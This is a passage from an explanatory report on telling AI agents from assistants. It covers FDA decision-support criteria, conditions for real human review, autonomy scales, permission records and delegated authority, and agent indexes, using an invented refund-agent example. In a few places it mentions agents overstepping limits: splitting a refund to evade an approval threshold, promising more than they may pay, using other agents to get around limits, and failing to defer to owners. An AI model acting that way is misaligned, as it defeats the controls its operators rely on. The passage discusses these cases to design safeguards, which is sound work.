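- It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health care professional.
- It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software for a decision about a patient.

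*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the criteria. The FDA issued this non-binding guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version it published three weeks earlier.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians in plain language what information the software uses, how it works and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should also mention missing or unexpected data about the patient. In one FDA example, software uses age and daily step counts to suggest follow-up options for a patient with chronic lung disease. The clinician can see the step counts and their dates, whether some days are missing, and how the patient compares with similar people.

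Information isn't enough if the clinician has no time to use it. The FDA doesn't accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the fourth criterion. For example, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems can escape enforcement, but one that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours can't.

The statute's criteria don't mention time. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance had already accused the agency of adding conditions without a basis in the statute. The FDA's justification is that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, for which it cites one conference paper from 2004. Newer evidence is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't make experts follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting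 errors larger. The simpler justification is that people can't review the basis for a recommendation if they don't have time to read it.

Under the guidance, software that offers only one recommendation fails the third criterion because the FDA considers that a specific output or directive doesn't "support" a professional's judgement. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An example is a tool that suggests a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history.

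Software can fail the criteria for the exemption and still only recommend. A program that marks a suspicious spot on an X-ray and leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist is a regulated device because it analyses an image. Software that advises patients, who may be less able to judge the advice, doesn't qualify for the exemption either.

In the US, the Cures Act exemption depends on what the software is *intended* to let clinicians do, so a well-documented tool could remain exempt in a hospital where nobody reads the documentation. In the EU's SCHUFA case, by contrast, the Court considered how lenders used the score in practice.

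### What a reviewer needs

The access test depends only on the system's configuration. If nothing happens until a person releases it, the system is an assistant. An organisation should go further before it describes a deployment as "recommendation-only". The person who decides should have four things:

- **Time** to examine the case as well as the recommendation. The evaluator can time a careful review and compare it with the workload.
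- **Information** that doesn't come only from the system. A summary of the complaint isn't enough if the summary is wrong, so the clerk also needs the customer's messages and the order record. An explanation written by the AI can't replace them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.
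- **Authority** to refuse without a penalty. A rule that clerks must justify every disagreement, but never an agreement, pushes them towards agreeing.
- **A record of disagreeing** when the recommendation is wrong. Without it, the organisation has shown only that its reviewer could disagree.

The first three are conditions that managers control, and the record is evidence that the conditions are enough. If any of the four is missing, the software is still an assistant, but the organisation should treat its recommendations as decisions when assessing legal duties and risks.

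Setting a target for how often reviewers disagree with the system would be a poor substitute for these requirements, because a clerk who must reject five of every hundred recommendations can do so by turning down five honest customers.

### The clerk who accepts 99 of 100 suggestions

Suppose the refund clerk accepts 99 of the assistant's last 100 recommendations. The review was perfect if the rejected recommendation was the only wrong one, but if ten were wrong, the clerk caught at most one. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so the shop has to find out how many recommendations were wrong. It could ask a second clerk to decide the same 100 complaints without seeing the assistant's advice, then investigate each difference.

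The shop can also test the clerk with wrong advice, as the experiments did. It might invent 40 complaints that should be refused, such as a claim for a parcel the customer had already returned for a refund. The clerk decides 20 of them without a recommendation. The other 20 arrive over several weeks among ordinary complaints, each with a recommendation to pay. The shop uses dummy accounts so that no money moves. The clerk should know that the shop runs such tests, but not which complaints are invented.

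If the clerk refuses 17 of the 20 claims without advice and 16 with wrong advice, the assistant has little influence on the decision. If the clerk refuses only 4 with wrong advice, the assistant is deciding most of these cases. No law or study sets a threshold, and 20 claims are too few to detect a small effect, but a drop from 17 to 4 is hard to explain by chance.

The result probably depends on how the shop organises the work. The table compares the two arrangements from the earlier example, in which the shop cut staff and raised the clerk's workload.

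| Requirement | Twenty complaints a day | Sixty complaints an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Over 20 minutes each in an eight-hour day | One minute each |
| Information | Opens the order and the customer's messages | Has the same access, but no time to use it |
| Authority | Can refuse without giving a reason | Must write a reason for each disagreement |
| Record | One rejection in 100; needs the test with wrong advice | One rejection in 100; the test would show how much the clerk misses |
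| Recommendation-only? | Yes, if the clerk passes the test | No |

A clerk who passes the test in the slower arrangement can accept 99 recommendations out of 100 and still be making the decisions. The shop doesn't need to run the test on the faster arrangement before changing its description of the system, because a careful review takes three minutes and the clerk has only one, part of which they must spend writing if they disagree.

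## Grading autonomy and permissions

Two refund agents with the same model and tools can differ in how much they do without checking with a person. One might pay refunds of up to $200 without asking, while the other asks a clerk about anything over $20. To describe the difference, an evaluator has to separate what a system can do, what it has permission to do, and what it may do without asking.

The refund agent's language model could probably write a command that deletes the shop's order database, but the shop hasn't given the agent permission to run one. The agent may prepare a $300 refund, but a clerk must approve the payment. It may pay a $120 refund without approval.

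### Capability, permission and autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. The paper compares an agent that can only call a calculator, but runs constantly in the background of an application and does large volumes of sums unsupervised, with one that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. The calculator agent has higher autonomy but lower "agency", which here means the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. The OECD uses "agency" in a stricter sense. A buyer who asked only about autonomy would worry more about the calculator agent, even though the agent with many tools deserves more concern.

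*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the oil company ExxonMobil separates what an AI system can do from what it is allowed to do. Reviewers first grade the system's capability from C1 to C5. That grade sets a ceiling on its allowed autonomy, which runs from A1 to A5. Reviewers then choose a level within that ceiling at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where the system acts only when a person calls on it, the developers have to redesign the application.

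The company gives two of its systems one level less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and carry out a whole repair (C4), but a person supervises it and approves consequential steps (A3), because a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can complete tasks with tools (C3) but may only advise (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well.

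The ceiling works better for these systems than for simple software. The refund script would rank no higher than C1, which has a ceiling of A1, yet it safely pays refunds all night because its job is narrow. Zheng and colleagues accept that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tight scope, but their table of ceilings doesn't include this exception.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation since at least 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank published a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) later defined levels of driving automation, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted to AI agents in general. Feng and colleagues based their levels for agents on the role of the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's levels, which it traces back through the SAE levels to the 1978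 scale.

| Level | SAE driving levels | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver does everything | A.0: acts only as the principal dictates | No such level |
| 1 | One automated function assists the driver | A.1: does a single automated task | Operator: the user plans the work and starts or approves each action |
| 2 | Several functions combine; the driver stays engaged | A.2: does a range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | Collaborator: user and agent share the planning and the work |
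| 3 | The car drives in some conditions; the driver must be ready to take control | A.3: does most tasks; the principal helps with critical decisions | Consultant: the agent leads and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | The car drives in some conditions with no help from the driver | A.4: does all tasks in some circumstances; the principal oversees the rest | Approver: the agent asks only when it is stuck or an action is consequential |
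| 5 | The car drives in all conditions | A.5: does all tasks without oversight | Observer: the user can read logs and press an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues show that one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, could operate at any of their levels. In their example, a user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. At level 3, the user can comment on the agent's findings and ask for changes but can't take over. At level 4, the agent asks only for things like a password or approval of its proposed format. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report.

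The name "approver" is easy to misread because Feng uses it for a user whom the agent contacts only occasionally. A user who must approve every action is an "operator" on this scale, at the level where the agent has the least autonomy.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded the first three systems in the next table on their own scale. The other grades follow from the wording of each scale.

| System | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Feng and colleagues | Why the grades differ |
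|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | A.2 | Level 1 | It handles many tasks but does nothing until the user writes |
| AlphaGo, playing Go | A.3 | Level 5 during a game | People start and end games, but nobody helps to choose moves |
| Waymo's driverless car | A.4 | Level 4 for remote staff, about 5 for the passenger | The grade depends on who counts as the user |
| Refund script | A.1 | Level 5 | It does one task, with nobody involved |
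| Refund agent | A.4 | Level 4 | They don't: it works alone up to $200, and a clerk handles the rest |

The grades differ most for the refund script because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's rise with the share of tasks a system can handle, and so partly measure capability, while Feng's rise only as the user's involvement falls. The same difference explains why sources seem to disagree about whether fully autonomous agents exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria and benchmarks, reports that none is operating yet, whereas Feng and colleagues place two existing systems at level 5: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which does research projects. Both can work without a user, though neither can do every task in every condition.

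To reach level 3 on Mirsky's (2025) scale, an agent must recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. *Agents of Chaos* puts its agents at level 2 because they couldn't reliably tell when to defer to their owners, even though they could send email, run commands and manage files. A level 2 grade therefore doesn't mean that an agent is closely supervised. On Feng's scale, the same weakness could raise an agent's grade, because an agent that never notices it needs help asks for less of it.

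Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which at the refund desk is arguably the customer. By that definition, an agent that asked the customer five questions and the shop none would seem consultative, even though the shop had no say in the payment. For oversight, the evaluator should grade how involved the principal (the shop and its staff) is, and record which scale the grade comes from.

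### Assigning a grade from evidence

A vendor's documentation is the quickest evidence to check. It usually describes the available approval settings and their defaults, but not the settings a particular customer chose. Logs show how often the agent waited for a person and what that person answered, but they cover only situations that have arisen. If a log contains no refund over $200, reading the scaffold's code or testing a copy of the agent can show whether it would stop for one.

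According to *Defining AI Agents*, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test whether an agent can complete set tasks. A high score is poor evidence of autonomy, because a developer can make a very capable agent ask for approval before every step.

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues tried grading autonomy by inspecting the code of applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. They graded five attributes as lower, middle or higher. The last column applies their criteria to the refund agent, assuming it runs in a container (a sealed-off part of a computer) with restricted internet access.

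| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | Middle: three preset tools |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer | Lower |
| Orchestration | Interactions set in advance | No limit on interactions | Middle: at most 20 tool calls |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | Middle: only above $200 |
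| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | Middle: a payment log |

Some of these grades depend on a single setting, such as AutoGen's `human_input_mode`, which a developer can set to "always", "terminate" or "never". Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy grade for human involvement. Most developers had kept the framework's default settings, so whoever chooses the defaults has a lot of influence over how people supervise agents.

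Three researchers graded each application. Their agreement was 0.64 overall but only 0.30 for actions, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on actions was low partly because developers can add tools from outside the framework. This is a serious weakness for grading a refund agent, whose most important feature is a payment tool that the shop added.

A setting can also be misleading. An application may have one agent that consults the user while several others work unseen. Even an agent set to "always" can continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. The refund agent's low grade for environment is misleading because the container protects the computer, but the payment tool still reaches the shop's bank account.

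Cihon and colleagues leave open whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. Because a hundred searches may matter less than one click on "pay", a more useful measure than the number of approvals is the most consequential thing the agent can do between them. For the refund agent, that is at least a $200 payment, and far more if it can make many such payments in a row.

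Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent attempts a set of tasks with a person or another AI system on standby:

1. The agent first works alone. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the helper approves or rejects its actions, as a level 4 user would.
3. The helper becomes more involved in each further round until the agent reaches the success rate. The kind of help it needed determines its level.

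This procedure can give the wrong grade to an unreliable agent. Suppose the required success rate is 90%, and the refund agent settles 70% of complaints correctly by itself but 92% with a clerk's advice. The evaluation would put it at level 3, even though in the shop it pays refunds without any advice. The result shows how much help the agent *needs*, whereas Feng's definition of autonomy concerns how much involvement its design requires. A shop should find out both, because an agent that needs more help than it gets is making mistakes that nobody catches.

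### Autonomy certificates

Customers often can't inspect an agent's code or run long trials. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body do this for them and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute, a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, or a company. The closest existing example they give is the internet company Cloudflare, which provides certificates for websites that meet basic requirements.

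To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests and either grant the certificate or ask for a revised submission. A certificate would apply only to a specific combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that could edit a database, for instance, the agent would need a new certificate, though a minor change could go through a faster review.

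Certificates could focus testing on the behavior that matters at each level. An issuer might test long-term planning in agents at levels 4 and 5, and when and how agents ask for advice at levels 2 and 3. Certificates could also help developers combine agents, since a team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents would be hard to steer or audit.

The main difficulty is that customers can change an agent's settings after the issuer has tested it. The certified level may no longer apply if a manager raises the refund agent's limit or a user clicks "always allow", which Anthropic's usage study found experienced users do more often. Either the issuer would have to certify the agent at its most permissive settings, or the developer would have to lock the settings.

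A certificate also doesn't measure how carefully people use their control over an agent. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that needs one click from its user to do so. If the user always clicks, the two agents pose much the same risks.

### The objection that autonomy is not a scale

Osmond and Jego, in *Mind the Gap*, regard levels of autonomy as a fallacy. They object to the phrase "varying levels of autonomy", which both the EU's AI Act and the US standards agency NIST use. In their view, it puts chatbots and agents on a single spectrum, where they differ only in how present a person is.

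They argue that the real difference between a chatbot and an agent is structural. A chatbot produces one output and stops, whereas an agent calls tools in a loop. A developer has to build that loop and connect it to tools; removing the person from a chatbot doesn't create it. Regulators who look only at whether a human is present may therefore miss the decisions they could audit, such as which functions the developer lets the model call.

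This is a good reason not to use an autonomy scale to decide whether something is an agent. The refund script is at level 5 on Feng's scale, which would wrongly make it an agent. Under the control-flow test, the open loop is already a difference in kind.

Autonomy can vary by degree among systems that all run in a loop. Osmond and Jego define autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the function call. A developer can require that step for every call, some calls or none. Three refund agents could have identical loops and tools, with a clerk confirming every payment in the first, payments over $200 in the second, and nothing in the third. The shop would supervise them very differently. Osmond and Jego also distinguish between level 3, 4 and 5 systems when they criticise definitions that leave out simpler agents, so they find levels useful too.

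*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a more detailed arrangement, in which an agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The agent moves up a level only with evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, but moves down automatically if the quality of its work drops. For example, a refund agent might settle claims for late deliveries alone but still ask a human about claims for damaged goods.

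A single autonomy grade cannot fully describe an agent whose permissions differ by tool. An agent that can make payments without approval but must ask before writing to customers is neither more nor less autonomous than one with the opposite settings. The evaluator should therefore record the approval setting for each tool and treat an overall level as a summary.

### What a permission record contains

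The World Economic Forum (2025) treats autonomy and authority as separate design choices. A robot vacuum cleaner has medium autonomy and low authority, because it navigates on its own but can do little else. A personal digital assistant may work across several systems, read sensitive data and act for its user, so it needs much more scrutiny.

A later playbook, the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), defines authority as permission to read, write, execute, communicate or transact. Authority can include the power to make binding commitments, which is easy to overlook in an agent that only sends messages. If the refund agent promises a customer $500, the shop may face a dispute even though the agent can't pay that much.

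The playbook recommends a written authorisation for each deployment, so a company that uses one product in two workflows needs two. It sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. For each consequential action, it also records whether people can reverse the action, who approves it and where problems go. A workable record covers seven items:

- tools, with a note of which ones the agent may use freely, only with approval, or never
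- data it may read, and data it may change
- credentials, meaning the accounts and passwords it uses
- spending limits, both for each transaction and in total
- duration, as an expiry date or a maximum number of uses
- reversibility of each action, including who could undo it and how
- whether it may delegate work to other agents, and with what permissions

An agent can exceed a total spending limit even if the payment system checks every payment against it. Suppose $150 remains in the day's refund budget and the agent handles two $120 refunds at the same moment. If the system checks both before it pays either, both pass, and the shop overspends by $90. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that avoids this by reserving the money before issuing a single-use credential.

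Expiry dates have a similar weakness, because a fast agent can do a lot of damage in an hour. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, suggests also limiting how many times an agent can use a credential. A credential that allows ten payments of up to $200 limits the shop's loss to $2,000, even if staff react slowly.

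Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. An agent allowed both to read customers' addresses and to email strangers could leak the addresses. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys possible safeguards, including a design that keeps a history of each session and blocks forbidden combinations of actions.

Reversibility depends on the setting as well as the action. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes as reversible if a version-control system keeps the earlier code, but not an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process. A refund falls somewhere between, because the shop can ask for the money back but may not get it.

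### Identity and delegated authority

A record of permissions is little use if nobody can tell who used them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) lists three facts that an outside party should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for the action. If the refund agent logs in to the payment service with a clerk's password, the login looks like the clerk's own, and the service can verify none of these facts.

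South calls this impersonation and recommends replacing it with delegation. Under delegation, the agent presents a digital token that names both itself and the person who authorized it. The shop can then tell from the log whether the clerk or the agent made a wrong payment. Agents that click through websites like a person are harder to identify, because the site may not be able to tell their clicks from the user's.

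Under the World Economic Forum's rule, an agent that passes work to another can't delegate authority it doesn't have. The second agent may use only permissions that both agents hold, which prevents the first from getting around its limits by asking one with more permissions. Read literally, though, the rule would also stop a fraud-checking agent from opening the fraud files whenever a shop's refund agent, which can't open them, requested a check. The shop could solve this by giving the refund agent permission to request a yes-or-no answer but not to open the files.

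South describes two ways to narrow permissions at each step. In one, the agent asks a central server for a more limited token to pass on, which takes time but makes the token easier to cancel. In the other, the agent restricts the token itself without contacting the server. This is faster, but if the user withdraws the first agent's access, there may be no immediate way to cancel the tokens it has already passed on. Shared agents complicate cancellation further. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* covers one design in which a shared agent stays accessible as long as at least one independent authorisation for it remains valid, so one manager's withdrawal wouldn't cut off another manager's team.

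Asking a person to approve every action isn't a practical alternative. In South's example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it earns the most clicks. That instruction could lead to hundreds of changes within seconds, and an analyst who had to approve each one would soon approve them without reading them. South suggests setting limits in advance, having software enforce them, and asking a person only about unusual requests.

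Google's Agent Payments Protocol offers both approaches for purchases. The user signs an "intent mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy, and a "cart mandate" for the particular purchase. If the user has authorised the task in advance, the agent can produce the cart mandate itself, provided the purchase exactly meets the original conditions. The agent may have the same permission to spend in both cases, but it has more autonomy in the second.

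### The refund agent's permission record

The record below extends the refund agent's one-page description, again with some invented details. The right-hand column lists problems the shop might notice while filling in the record.

| Item | Current setting | Problem or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted without asking | Look up orders, message customers, pay up to $200 | Messages could promise more than $200; the instructions should forbid this, and staff should check a sample |
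| Conditional | Refunds over $200, which a clerk must approve | The agent could split a $300 refund into two payments; the limit should apply to each order |
| Prohibited | Everything else, including changes to customer accounts | None, because the agent has no tool for these actions |
| Data | Reads all orders | It needs only the orders of the customer who complained |
| Credentials | The shop's payment login, which clerks also use | The log can't separate the agent's payments from the clerks'; the agent needs its own login |
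| Spending | $200 per payment, with no total | Add a limit of $2,000 a day |
| Duration | No expiry | Renew every three months, and after any change of model |
| Reversibility | Lookups change nothing; nobody can unsend a message; customers may not return a payment | Delay payments by an hour so that staff can cancel them |
| Delegation | May not use other agents | Review if the shop adds a fraud-checking agent |
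| Who can change the record | The manager | Have a second person confirm any increase in a limit |

The refund agent rates A.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale and level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. A daily limit of $2,000 would change neither grade, because the agent would still pay refunds without asking. But if a fraudster found a complaint that always earned a $200 refund and sent it 100 times on a Saturday, the shop would lose $20,000 without the limit and at most $2,000 with it. The clerk who checks 20 cases each Friday might not notice for six days.

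## Combining the tests and classifying real systems

The tests can conflict. The refund script is at the top of Feng's autonomy scale, even though people wrote all its steps. The refund assistant can't pay anyone but may choose its own searches. An evaluator can combine the results in two ways. Under a threshold rule, a system is an agent if and only if it meets every criterion on a list. A graded profile records how far the system meets each criterion, without classifying it as an agent or a non-agent.

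### Four characteristics that come in degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, describe four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions for reaching it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
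- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach far ahead.

A person using a search engine for a literature review types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the document. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and then finds the papers and compiles the review itself. WebGPT, an early language model that could browse the web, did this to some extent.

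Chan and colleagues chose not to define agency as a yes-or-no property, because the disciplines that use the word disagree about it. They also distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product they are making, so they are autonomous without having agency. The refund script is similar. It has a direct impact, but it does no planning and its every step is specified in advance.

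Underspecification is harder to apply to a spam filter that learned from examples. Nobody specified how to recognise spam, but people did specify what happens to a message once the filter has labelled it. The control-flow test gives a clearer answer because it depends only on the choice of steps.

### The AI Agent Index as a threshold rule

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, built a decision graph around the four characteristics to decide whether each system belonged in a public database of agents. They left out any system without a "meaningfully higher degree of agency" than ChatGPT-4o, which could hold a conversation and search the web. Their index covers 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. Many customer-service products that vendors call agentic didn't qualify.

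A comparison with a named product is simple to apply, but it goes out of date when the product changes. ChatGPT gained more tools, and the next edition of the index included it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the comparison with four criteria, and a system had to meet all of them.

| Criterion | What the system must do | Working threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user | At least level 2 on Feng's scale, where user and agent share the planning and the work |
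| Goal complexity | Break a high-level objective into subgoals | Reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, without step-by-step instructions |
| Environmental interaction | Change its surroundings substantially, beyond conversation | Write access to a computer, and a choice of tools |
| Generality | Handle vague instructions and adapt to new, related tasks | No number; a single narrow function isn't enough |

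This is the most developed threshold rule for agents because an outsider can check most of it, but two of its thresholds are questionable. Staufer and colleagues treat level 2 on Feng's scale as equivalent to A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, where a system does most tasks independently. A system that shares the work evenly with its user would meet level 2 but not A.3.

The minimum of three tool calls is also somewhat arbitrary. The refund agent settled the grinder complaint with exactly three calls: an order lookup, a message and a payment. If the shop put the order record in the agent's instructions and capped the agent at two calls, it would fall below the minimum but still pay the customer $120.

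Staufer and colleagues used language models with web search to find 95 candidates, and 30 entered the index. The other 65 aren't all false agents, because a product also had to be significant, publicly available, and usable without software engineering skills. A product could qualify as significant if, for example, its developer was worth at least $1 billion or people searched for it at least 10,000 times. The ratio of 30 to 95 therefore isn't an estimate of agent washing, and the drop from 67 systems to 30 doesn't mean that there were fewer agents.

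The autonomy of the 30 products varied with their type, and often within a single product.

| Type of product | Number | Usual level on Feng's scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 for chat-first assistants | ChatGPT Agent ranges from 2 to 4 and asks before sensitive steps such as checkout |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 | Perplexity's Comet gives users no way to take part once a task has started |
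| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 1 to 2 while staff design an agent; often 3 to 5 once it runs | HubSpot's Breeze reaches 5 when a change in the data triggers it |

Staufer and colleagues based these grades on documentation, websites and demonstrations, and ran no experiments. Where a platform lets customers build agents, the researchers graded the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, so a cautious customer's version could be much less autonomous.

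### What the generality criterion excludes

The generality criterion and a separate requirement that products be general-purpose exclude agents that only write code or only analyse legal documents. They exclude GitHub Copilot but not Claude Code, because Claude Code can do general tasks by writing code. They would also exclude the refund agent, however many refunds it paid, and Waymo's driverless car.

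That is reasonable for a catalogue of the products with the broadest impact. Staufer and colleagues say they aren't offering a definition of "agent", and their list shouldn't serve as one. Researchers often narrow their scope like this. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, excluded 552 papers on vehicles, drones and other physical devices before reviewing 21 on agentic AI. Using either selection as a definition would mean that a driverless car can't be an agent.

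### Agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade each system on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality instead of using a single cut-off. They call the result an agentic profile.

A complex goal can be compared to a large maze with many steps, many choices at each junction and some actions to perform in parallel. Switching off a light is a simple goal, while setting the right interest rate for a national economy is a complex one. One way to measure how complex a goal a system can handle is by how long a person would take to do the tasks it does reliably.

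| Grade | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No goal | Can't perform a task in any domain |
| 1 | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic |
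| 4 | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague objectives | All human cognitive tasks |

They used the scales to profile four systems:

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo's driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
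| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo gets GC.2 because its only aim is to win, which takes a long sequence of moves. Waymo's car gets GC.4 because it has to balance safety, speed and comfort while planning a route and obeying traffic rules. Claude is as general as ChatGPT-3.5, but its tools raise its efficacy and its stronger reasoning lets it handle more complex goals.

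The grades only rank systems within each dimension, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't add them. A step from G.1 to G.2 isn't equal to a step from E.3 to E.4. Adding the grades would give AlphaGo 7, ChatGPT-3.5 10, Claude 13 and Waymo's car 14. ChatGPT-3.5, which can't act without a person, would then be more of an agent than AlphaGo, which plays a whole game of Go unaided.

Some of the grades are open to dispute. ChatGPT-3.5 is graded GC.3, which requires a system to break a complex goal into subgoals. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also say that it lacks the reasoning to do this when a goal is complex enough, so GC.2 would be defensible too.

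Even this graded method has a minimum threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something isn't an agent if it has no goal or can't influence an environment. This excludes so little that ChatGPT-3.5 passes, although they cautiously describe the four systems as kinds of "AI agent or proto-agent". A profile can therefore show how two systems differ, but a shop can't use it to decide whether a rule about "AI agents" applies to its refund assistant.

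### Bent's entry test and five dimensions

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, combines the two approaches. A system must first meet three minimum requirements:

- It has a measurable and lasting effect on its environment.
- It pursues goals through planning and action over several steps.
- It keeps a representation of its environment that persists between interactions.

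A system that passes is graded "threshold", "intermediate" or "advanced" on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, learning and adaptation, autonomy, and temporal coherence (the ability to operate consistently over time by using memory).

An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner passes the entry test. Bent puts it at the threshold level for environmental interaction and goals because it does little besides clean floors. It is weakest on learning, but it reaches the intermediate level for temporal coherence, because it stores maps and its cleaning history, and for autonomy, because it returns to its charger when the battery is low.

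Simple chatbots and basic classifiers fail the entry test. Static expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules that specialists supplied, also fail because they do nothing to their environment. Bent gives this reason and a weaker one, that they don't learn. Learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner can't improve with experience either.

In September 2026, Lassiter and Bent added a way to measure the five dimensions. Their review, *Defining AI Agents*, introduces the Agent Compendium, a public online resource that matches each dimension to existing metrics and benchmarks. One of the metrics in the review, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives a system 1 point for each tool it uses in the best way, −1 for each misuse and −0.5 for each time it ignores a better tool. The total is then divided by the number of opportunities to use a tool. If the refund agent had ten opportunities,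 took seven well, misused one tool and twice ignored a better one, it would score:

```
(7 × 1 − 1 × 1 − 2 × 0.5) / 10 = 0.5
```

A navigation metric works similarly. A robot that reaches its target by a 20-metre route when a 10-metre one was available scores 0.5 for that trip.

These metrics help with grading but not with the entry test, because they measure how well a system performs. A refund agent that scored 0.1 for tool use would use tools poorly, but it would still be an agent.

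### How ASTELD records a range

*ASTELD* grades whole platforms for building or running agents on six axes: architecture, security, tool integration, execution, level of autonomy, and deployment. Each platform gets the category that fits its default or most typical use. If its common set-ups differ too much to fit one category, its profile shows a range.

OpenClaw, for example, gets "L2/L4" for autonomy. Its developers designed it to ask for approval of each action, but most users choose "allow always", and it then completes complex goals by itself. A single grade would leave out either how it was designed or how most people use it.

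Six axes were enough to give each of eight platforms a different profile. But a platform's grade doesn't classify what customers build on it. The workflow platform n8n has a grade of L3, but a company could use it to build a workflow that doesn't use a model to make any decisions.

### A decision procedure

The most useful way to combine the tests is to use a threshold to decide whether a system is an agent and a profile to describe its other characteristics. The threshold can use few criteria, because most of the criteria in these schemes describe what kind of agent a system is.

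1. **Describe the deployed configuration.** Use the one-page form. If parts of the system work differently, classify each part.
2. **Find what decides the steps.** People may have written every step and condition, or they may have written the steps and left a model to supply text or a value. In a loop, the model chooses the steps.
3. **Check each tool for whether it recommends or acts.** One tool that acts without a person's decision is enough to make the system one that acts.
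4. **Look up the provisional class** in the table below.
5. **If the class is "agent", test the goal.** Name a plausible goal and apply the causal test. If the system doesn't adapt, try another goal. If it still doesn't, record the class as undecided.
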